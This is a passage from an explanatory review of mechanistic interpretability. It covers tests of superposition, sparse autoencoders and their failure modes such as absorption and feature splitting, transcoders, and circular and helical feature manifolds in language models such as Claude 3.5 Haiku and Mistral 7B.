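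Since nobody knows the true features, the researchers used three kinds of candidate. The first was contrastive directions, which are differences between the average activations of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these, covering gender, sentiment, verb tense and various human and programming languages. The second kind came from MELBO, an unsupervised method that searches for directions with large effects on later layers. The third came from the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

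| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in six model families and when the layers, prompts and measure of distance were changed, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. The effect is modest, since at these directions' median value of 2.30 an even mixture needs a change only about 5 per cent larger than a single direction does.

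The effect may be so small because the candidate directions don't exactly match the true ones. In a toy model with known features, the true directions gave a p of 3 to 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. This makes a larger effect in language models plausible but doesn't show that there is one, because the toy model has two layers and its features are either on or off.

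The controls exclude several simpler explanations. If the models were robust to small changes in general, random directions would have given the same p as the candidates. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, show that high variance isn't enough to explain the candidates' p. The random pairs show the same for taking differences between real activations.

Other explanations are possible. The researchers point out that real activation vectors may lie near a curved surface, and that the model may simply pull altered vectors back towards it. In preliminary work, they also searched for directions with a high p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

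A high p doesn't require superposition, because a layer with one neuron per feature, each with its own threshold, could also respond more to single features than to mixtures. The experiment tested only a few dozen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. It also excluded 210 of the 528 contrastive pairs because their overlaps were 0.1 or more, and these pairs would interfere most. The result is the best evidence so far that language models treat some directions as special in the way error correction requires, but it doesn't show that there are more such directions than dimensions.

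### Has anyone counted the features?

Unless researchers first assume a list of features, none of these tests shows that a model has more features than dimensions, counting only features that can be recovered and that the model uses. None of them measures a trained network's packing degree, which is the number of readable features per dimension.

Researchers could in principle count the features in a layer to check whether they outnumber its dimensions. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, they could label text for more than 4,096 properties chosen in advance and test whether one decoder can read them all on new text. They would then have to change each property's value inside the model and check that the model's behaviour changed accordingly. They would also have to decide whether closely related properties, such as "contract" and "legal text", count separately.

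*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports tens to hundreds of thousands of features in models with 2,560 to 5,120 dimensions, without learning a set of directions. Each feature is a pattern of positive and negative signs over a small set of coordinates. The median size of this set ranges from 15 to 106, depending on the model. A decoder detects a feature by counting how many signs match its pattern. There are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose 15 coordinates out of 2,560 and give each a sign, so the number of possible patterns is practically unlimited.

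The paper presents sign patterns as an alternative to superposition because they don't need orthogonal directions. But each pattern is also a direction, with entries of 1, −1 and 0, and at most 2,560 of these can be mutually orthogonal in 2,560 dimensions. If a model uses tens of thousands of them, and a decoder can recover their values, they meet the definition of superposition, though the decoder is unusual. The count still depends on the procedure that selected the patterns, just as the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder depends on the size its designer chose.

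## Recovering features from activations with sparse autoencoders

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each activation vector is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by that feature's value. Researchers who want to list a trained model's features usually have only the activation vectors. If they also knew the directions, they could often recover the values with compressed sensing. Since they know neither, they search for both at once, which is called dictionary learning. The set of directions they find is called a dictionary.

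Many dictionaries fit the data equally well unless we also assume that features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values 3 and 1. Their sum, (3, 1), is also 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1), so the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) fit it just as well. But if usually only one of the features is active, most activation vectors lie along an axis. Rebuilding one of these vectors takes one nonzero value with the true directions and two with the alternatives. Dictionary learning therefore looks for directions that can rebuild each vector from few nonzero values. It can't separate two features that always have the same value, because the data then contain only the sum of their directions.

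### From activation vector to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, trained to output a copy of its input. The hidden layer usually has many more units than the input has dimensions, and these units are called latents. With N latents, the autoencoder computes

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N + c

The first line is the encoder, a layer of ReLU neurons with learned vectors eᵢ and constants bᵢ. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's value by a direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c. So eᵢ is an estimate of a readout direction, dᵢ of a feature direction and zᵢ of a feature value. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

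‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose strength λ the researcher chooses.

Suppose an autoencoder has two inputs and three latents, and its encoder and decoder both use the directions at 120 degrees from earlier: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let each bᵢ be −0.2, c be zero and λ be 0.4. For h = (2.9, 0.3), the dot products are 2.9, −1.19 and −1.71. Adding bᵢ to each gives 2.7, −1.39 and −1.91, and the ReLU leaves 2.7, 0 and 0. The output is 2.7 × (1, 0) = (2.7, 0). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13 and the penalty is 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08, for a total loss of 1.21.

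If the constants were zero, the output would be (2.9, 0), which is closer to the input, but the loss would rise to 1.25. The penalty therefore makes latents smaller than the feature values they represent, an effect known as shrinkage. Halving zᵢ and doubling dᵢ would halve the penalty without changing the output, so researchers either fix the length of each dᵢ at one or multiply zᵢ by the length of dᵢ in the penalty.

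A TopK autoencoder replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the others to zero. With k = 1, it would keep the 2.9 in the example without shrinking it. BatchTopK chooses the largest latents across a batch of tokens, while JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves values above it unchanged.

All these designs assume that the model adds features linearly, that few features are active at once, and that one number along one direction describes each feature. A feature that lies along a curve breaks the last assumption, and several latents may then each cover a different part of the curve.

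### A layer of 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, first tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition. Even when they let only one neuron be active at a time, the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a text has one of four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by a different token, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain of the token after A and guesses among three otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69.

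"Towards Monosemanticity" decomposed a model that had already been trained, a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 ReLU neurons. It trained sparse autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion of the MLP's activation vectors. It used autoencoders rather than more powerful algorithms partly because such algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot. An autoencoder's encoder has the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at recovering features.

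Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98 per cent of those on which its value was above 5. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Another autoencoder, trained on a second transformer with a different random start, had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic-script latent.

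An autoencoder might only pick up patterns in the text, so Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the direction. They subtracted the latent's contribution from the activation vector, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held latents at a high value while the model wrote, the text matched the latents' descriptions. The autoencoder is trained without information about what later parts of the model do with the activations, so these effects are independent evidence that the model uses the directions.

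To assess typical latents, one of the researchers scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 counted as quite interpretable. Claude, Anthropic's language model, also used written descriptions of the latents and neurons to judge which tokens each one made more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50. As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a transformer with shuffled weights. Many of the autoencoder's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

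When the researchers replaced the MLP's activations with the autoencoder's output, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent. The study is good evidence that a layer contains directions that are easier to interpret than its neurons. But the researchers chose the number of latents, so the study doesn't show that 512 neurons hold 4,096 features. Another dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, and it is unclear whether to count these as separate features or as a single feature.

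### Claude 3 Sonnet

It was also unclear whether the method would work on a large model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the dictionary explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

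Many latents responded to quite abstract things. One was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code or to deception. To test whether a latent was specific, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus rate how well its description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They gave detailed results for four latents, chosen for their simple meanings. When they fixed the values of some latents while the model was writing, its output changed in line with the latents' descriptions. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers selected these successes and tuned the strength of each change by hand.

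About 65 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working latents. Only 2 per cent were dead in the smallest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues also found that a dictionary had to be larger to have a latent for a rarer concept, and they considered even their full set of latents incomplete.

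### One feature, many latents

In a larger dictionary, several more specific latents often replace one latent from a smaller dictionary. This is called feature splitting. The model may distinguish the specific cases, but splitting can also occur when it doesn't.

Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions from two round clusters, giving the data two features by construction. A dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, for penalty strengths up to about 7, because extra latents can reconstruct part of the difference between each point and the centre of its cluster. Even unlimited data would not remove this advantage, since splitting a feature across more latents lowers the loss itself. Makelov and colleagues also looked in GPT-2 small for a feature that records which of two names comes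 first in a sentence. They found it spread over at least ten latents, most of which were active on different small sets of prompts with no obvious theme.

### Latents that fall silent

Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when a latent that seems to detect a general property doesn't activate on some inputs that have it, because a more specific latent activates instead. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" along (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" along (0, 1). Most words that start with S have the activation vector (1, 0), but "short" has (1, 1). A faithful dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both activate on "short".

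The autoencoder can reach a lower loss with different latents. Let the first latent have the encoder vector (1, −1) and the decoder direction (1, 0), and the second have (0, 1) and (1, 1). On an ordinary S word, the first latent has the value 1 and the output is (1, 0). On "short", the first latent has the value 1 − 1 = 0 and the second has the value 1, so the output is (1, 1). Both reconstructions are still perfect, but "short" now needs one active latent instead of two, which lowers the penalty. The penalty is also lower when it accounts for the length of the second decoder direction, because 1.41 is less than 2. Absorption occurs here even though the two feature directions are orthogonal, so it doesn't require superposition.

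This example follows a construction by Chanin and colleagues that Shi and colleagues summarise. Chanin and colleagues also found a case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words beginning with S closely matched a probe for that property but was inactive on "short", where another latent was active instead. Removing this second latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to other letters, by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the second latent. Across many dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35 per cent and rose as dictionaries became larger and sparser. The rate depends on hand-set thresholds, and they tested only first letters. Even so, a single latent used to monitor a property is likely to miss some cases.

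Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging, in which one latent merges features that tend to occur together. Suppose the only activation vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often, and the dictionary has one latent. The average squared error is 0.5 if the latent's direction is (1, 0), but only 0.19 if it is (0.85, 0.53), which mixes the two features. The reconstruction term alone causes this, so a weaker sparsity penalty wouldn't prevent it.

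Changing the number of active latents doesn't avoid the problem either. With too few, latents mix correlated features, and with too many, they form other mixtures that match no feature. In SAEBench, a standard set of tests, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction and automated interpretability for every design tested, but worsened absorption for all except the Matryoshka autoencoder. That design must reconstruct its input using the first part of the dictionary alone, then a larger part, and so on. This encourages the early latents to stay general, but it imposes a hierarchy that the model may not have.

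### Different runs, different dictionaries

If latents were the model's own units, independent training runs should find the same ones. Shi and colleagues report mixed results on this. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents from different random starts, and 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappeared across runs carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the others mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, though, these unstable latents spanned much the same subspaces in each run. The runs seem to have produced different axes for these shared subspaces. In a plane, for example, one run might produce (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71).

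Training sparse autoencoders from the same random start can make the runs look more consistent than they are. One design had a reputation for stability, but its runs all began with the same directions. When researchers gave each run its own random start, the design was no more stable than others.

Dictionaries of different sizes also contain different latents. Leask and colleagues found latents in a large dictionary that resembled none in a smaller one. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by about 10 per cent, which shows that it was incomplete. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55 per cent of the directions' variance, using about four active latents for each. This suggests that many latents in the larger dictionary are combinations of simpler parts, though they did not test whether the model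 uses those parts.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary that explains 65 per cent of the variance leaves 35 per cent unexplained, and larger dictionaries may not close the gap. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share as

0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317

where N is again the number of latents. The formula gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for a million, and it never falls below 18.6 per cent. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different method might get below it.

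The reconstruction error has several likely causes. Rare features may have no latent, shrinkage lowers the values of active latents, and dead latents contribute nothing. Part of the activation vector may also be dense, meaning it changes on every input and can't be a sum of a few directions. The error isn't just noise, because Engels and colleagues could predict part of it from the activation vector with a linear formula, and larger dictionaries tended to do badly on the same texts as smaller ones.

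Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, so it doesn't measure how much the omissions affect the model's behaviour. At one site, an ordinary autoencoder used 593 latents for a cluster around a high-variance direction, although changing the activations along that direction barely affected the model's output after the first token. An autoencoder also trained to preserve the model's predictions used two latents there. But the omissions can matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues explained some of a small model's behaviour with networks of latents, and included the reconstruction errors as extra parts of the network. When they removed the errors from the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed.

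### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

Suppose a dictionary for a plane contains 36 directions, one every 10 degrees. Every vector in the plane is within 5 degrees of one of them, so a single latent can account for at least 99 per cent of its squared length, even if no real feature has exactly one of those directions. In thousands of dimensions, no feasible dictionary could cover every direction so closely, but a combination of many latents can still approximate a vector without any of them matching a feature.

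Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active per input. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's direction.

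When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200, while a plain TopK autoencoder found 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

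The test is hard because, with this many active features in 100 dimensions, even a sparse-optimisation decoder that knew every direction would be at about its limit. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the data contained enough information to find the directions. The other designs reconstructed the activations fairly well without finding them.

Some theorems guarantee that an autoencoder will find the true directions, but only under strict conditions on sparsity and on how the data are generated, and nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet those conditions. Board games are a middle ground between artificial data and language, because researchers know the state of the board. Shi and colleagues report a study of a transformer trained on chess moves, in which the best dictionaries scored 0.48 on how well their latents matched properties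 of the board. Ordinary linear probes scored 0.98, and dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11. The best dictionaries therefore recovered real information about the game, but much less than the activations contained.

### Directions close to a random start

For language models, where the true features are unknown, researchers usually judge a dictionary by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how high these scores would be if an autoencoder couldn't learn its directions properly. They took activations from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, and trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents. In one variant, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder vectors stayed fixed at random. These are the results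 for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can, for example, change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. On a test of how accurately written descriptions of latents predict when they are active, the autoencoder kept near its random start scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90.

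Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders do much the same thing. In one of their runs, the explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of training, when most of the directions were still close to where they began. Its final value was 0.86.

The comparison is less damaging than it first appears, because its headline figures take the best variant for each test, and no single variant comes close to the trained autoencoder on all of them. Requiring a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the random start also leaves a decoder direction considerable freedom. The direction 0.8r + 0.6w, where r is the random start and w is a feature direction orthogonal to it, meets the condition and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, compared with about 0.02 for unrelated directions. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the condition to 0.95, which permits a similarity of about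 0.3 with such a feature, detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. In both decoder variants, the encoder could also learn freely, and it determines when a latent is active, which is what descriptions and classifiers depend on.

The results show that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary's directions are the model's own. In a more demanding test, Makelov and colleagues measured whether changing a few latents could control GPT-2 small's choice between two people a sentence might refer to. A random decoder did markedly worse than a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict on autoencoders.

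### Probes against dictionaries

If a dictionary has found the model's features, its latents should be useful for detecting and changing them. In 2025, two groups compared dictionaries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on latents and on raw activations under conditions that might favour latents, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the type of text. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than classifiers on latents in every condition, although latents did better on some datasets. Adding latents to a collection of other methods did not reliably improve the results.

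Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts in two Gemma models. Probes and mean differences detected the concepts better than sparse autoencoder latents did. To test steering, they rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, adding the mean difference scored 0.24 and using a latent scored 0.17. Part of the gap came from choosing the wrong latent. Jørgensen and Hansen later used labelled examples to choose latents, and steering with them scored close to a fine-tuning method in the benchmark but below prompting.

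In all these comparisons, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. A probe needs labelled examples of a named property, whereas a dictionary can reveal properties that nobody thought to label. Marks and colleagues demonstrated this by training a classifier to infer people's professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted profession, so it learned to rely on gender. They identified the 67 latents in Pythia-70M that most affected the classifier's answers, and a person read examples for each and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24 to 76 per cent, and to 89 per cent after they trained the classifier further. Removing 55 latents at random left it at 24 per cent.

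The dictionary removed the need for balanced data or gender labels. The person still had to know the classifier's intended task, and Marks and colleagues did not compare the method with removing the gender direction found by a probe. In Gemma-2-2B, the improvement before further training was smaller, from 18 to 50 per cent. A rival method that built a new classifier from 20 hand-picked keywords reached 87 per cent in Gemma but only 68 per cent in Pythia.

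### Transcoders and weight decomposition

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer holds but not how the model computes it. If one dictionary describes the input to an MLP and another describes its output, the effect of an input latent on an output latent passes through the MLP's neurons and changes from one text to the next. Transcoders, the sparse imitations of an MLP that Shabalin and Piotrowski compared with neurons, avoid this by taking the MLP's place. The direct contribution of latent i to the input of a later latent j is then

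zᵢ(dᵢ·eⱼ)

Only zᵢ depends on the text, so researchers can calculate the strength of the connection, dᵢ·eⱼ, once from the transcoders' weights.

However, the connection belongs to the transcoders and matches the model only as far as they approximate it well. Findings differ on whether transcoders are as accurate as autoencoders of similar sparsity. In a newer version, the cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists through the model needs only one latent. In an 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, passed through the cross-layer transcoder's latents without going through an error term, compared with 37 per cent for separate transcoders of the same total size. Both versions take the attention patterns as given and don't explain them.

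Transcoders also inherit splitting, since the number of active units grows with the size of the dictionary. Weight decomposition writes a model's weight matrices as sums of simple pieces, without using an activation dictionary, and looks for pieces such that only a few are needed on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues applied a recent version to a language model with about 67 million parameters. The method requires that the pieces it marks as unimportant on an input can be removed in any combination without affecting the output, which discourages it from cutting one mechanism into many narrow ones. When they varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

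This stability is what one would hope for if the pieces were real parts of the model, but the decomposition only partly meets its own requirement. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for and found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal drastically changed the output. Shi and colleagues add that no outside group has checked the method, and that the model is far smaller than the Gemma models for which researchers have published full sets of dictionaries.

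## Features that need more than one dimension

Each feature described so far has a single number as its value and is represented by a single direction. That works for "this text is French", but it is awkward for the day of the week. If a model stored the day as a number from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, those two days would be at opposite ends of a line, although they are as close in time as Monday and Tuesday. If it gave each day its own orthogonal direction, every pair of days would be equally far apart, and the order would be lost. Arranging the days in a circle would keep the order and put Sunday next to Monday, but a circle requires two dimensions.

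### When a feature can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, let a feature's value be a short list of numbers. Any two ordinary features could pass for one feature with two numbers, so they needed a rule for when such a list is a genuine unit. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

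- The parts are independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place are roughly like this.
- The inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. "Breed of dog" is an example if each breed has its own coordinate, because a text about a poodle has zero for all the other breeds.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it. Points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin are irreducible. If the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. A straight line meets a circle in at most two points, so no rotation and shift can give a sizeable group of points a second coordinate of 0.

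Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the least information that a gives about b across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should score high on the first and low on the second. In tests on artificial data, the band contained 64 per cent of the points of a mixture but only 18 per cent of the points of an irreducible feature.

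With features of this kind, the sum in the linear representation hypothesis becomes

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix whose columns span that feature's own subspace. Superposition then means that many such subspaces are nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal. Engels and colleagues prove that the number that fit can still grow exponentially with m. In their guarantee, however, the exponent shrinks with the square of the number of dimensions per feature. If the guarantee is close to the true limit, a model has a strong reason to keep its features low-dimensional. Their upper bound is far higher, so the true cost is unknown.

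### Searching for circles

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find irreducible features without choosing them in advance. Two latents can span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active for almost every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large autoencoder should learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle, each with close neighbours on either side. The researchers therefore grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, reconstructed the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shape the points made.

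In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about 500 of them by eye. Three groups formed clear circles, for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. When they ranked all 1,000 groups by the two scores, these came 9th, 28th and 15th. In Mistral 7B, they also found circles for days and months, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

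The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, which changed the radius of the circle. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, with one dimension for strength and two for the day.

### Changing the day

A circle in a plot might have no effect on what the model does, so Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and the equivalent for months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

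They then changed the starting day inside the two better models. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the activations to a circle, moved the point from, say, Monday's position to Friday's, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about Friday. The effect faded after the models had copied the day to the last token of the prompt, around layers 15 to 17.

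Moving the point in the plane of the autoencoder's circle also changed the model's answer scores. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's score ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted to the arithmetic prompts. When the same two planes were used in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted plane gave none. This suggests that the autoencoder's plane is less specific to one layer than the fitted plane.

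Engels and colleagues also moved the point to positions it would not normally occupy, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. From the answers, they concluded that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day. The answer also seems to lie on a circle. After they subtracted the parts of the last token's activations that the starting day and the number of days each explained separately, the remainder formed a circle ordered by the correct answer.

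Another test was whether positions between the days on the circle have any meaning. If they don't, the circle is only seven points at the corners of a heptagon. Such a heptagon looks partly like a mixture, because a band through two corners contains two-sevenths of the days. In a late layer of Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" lay towards Tuesday, as they would on a continuous circle. This test covered only the positions of the activations, not their effect on the model's answers.

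### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) follows another ordered quantity, the length of the current line, through a whole computation. Emails, code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because the word and the space before it bring the line to 46 characters. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a line break instead. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths.

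Researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters in the current line with an R² of 0.985. Although one direction is enough to predict the count this well, the model may represent it in more than one dimension. The probe measures only how far the activation vector extends along that direction, and the vector may also move in other directions as the count changes. Similarly, a point's position along a coiled spring can be found by measuring along the spring's axis, even though the wire curves around it.

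Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages, which formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three components. Such a curve is called a feature manifold. A single number gives a point's position along the curve, though the curve itself spans several dimensions.

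In a dictionary of ten million latents, ten tracked the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and latents for higher counts had wider ranges. For most counts, two latents were active at once, and their relative strength indicated where the count lay between them. Reconstructing the activations from these ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

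The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. When the researchers removed the subspace that contains it, predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. They also changed whether the model predicted a line break by replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, altering only the six dimensions that contain the curve.

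### Why a curve helps

A curve fits a long path into a small space, so no activation vector has to be very long. It separates neighbouring counts no better than a straight line of the same length would.

Suppose that a model has to store the counts from 1 to 150 in vectors no longer than 1. On a line through the origin, the counts run from −1 to 1 and neighbours are 2/149, or 0.013, apart. Spread around a circle of radius 1, they are 0.042 apart. Four dimensions have room for two circles, and the count c can go around the first circle once and the second five times:

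(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ)/√2, where θ = 2πc/150

Every vector still has length 1, but the vectors for neighbouring counts are now 0.15 apart, 11 times as far as on the line. With the second circle alone, counts that differ by 30 would have the same vector, but adding the first circle puts their vectors 0.83 apart.

This curve is about 23 units long. A straight line of that length would separate neighbours just as well, but the vectors at its ends would be more than 11 units long. Layer normalisation would also undo most of the benefit, because it divides each vector by its length. Gurnee and colleagues point out that even an infinitely long straight line covers at most half a circle after this division.

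The price of the curve is that distant counts can resemble each other. For counts d apart, the dot product of their vectors is

(cos(2πd/150) + cos(10πd/150))/2

The overlap between the directions for two counts is 0.99 for neighbours, falls to −0.10 for counts 15 apart, and rises again to 0.65 for counts 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this rise and fall ringing, and found it in the averages for each count, in their probes and in the latents' decoder directions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours along the curve and repelled the rest. Ringing is a form of interference in which the overlaps follow a pattern, because they come from bending the curve to fit into few dimensions.

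### Comparing two curves

To detect that a line is about to end, the model has to compare the current count with the width of earlier lines. It stores that width at the line-break tokens, on a curve similar to the one for the count. An attention head can compare the two curves because it multiplies the current token's vector and each earlier token's vector by learned weights, then scores the earlier token by the dot product of the results.

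With one dimension for each quantity, this dot product could only multiply the count by the width. A count of 45 and a width of 50 would give 2,250, while a count of 100 and a width of 150 would give 15,000, although the second line is much further from its end. On a circle, the head can first rotate the count i by five steps. For a width of k, the score is then

cos(2π(i + 5 − k)/150)

which is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the width.

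Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work this way. In the residual stream, the probe directions for count and width had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25, and were most similar when the two numbers were equal. After multiplication by one head's weights, the similarity reached almost 1 and peaked where the count was slightly below the width. This head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

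One such head can't tell all the distances apart. The first head's output was nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The outputs of two other heads, with different offsets, varied most between 10 and 20 characters and between 5 and 15, respectively. Each head's output lay almost along a line, but the sum of the outputs was a curve in two dimensions that separated all the distances.

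Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so one linear readout can subtract the word's length from the characters remaining. In the example, 8 − 4 = 4 for "tin", which fits, and 8 − 9 = −1 for "aluminum", which doesn't. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues derived from average activations ranked a position with a line break above one without a line break 91 per cent of the time. Some errors occur because the model sometimes predicts the wrong next word.

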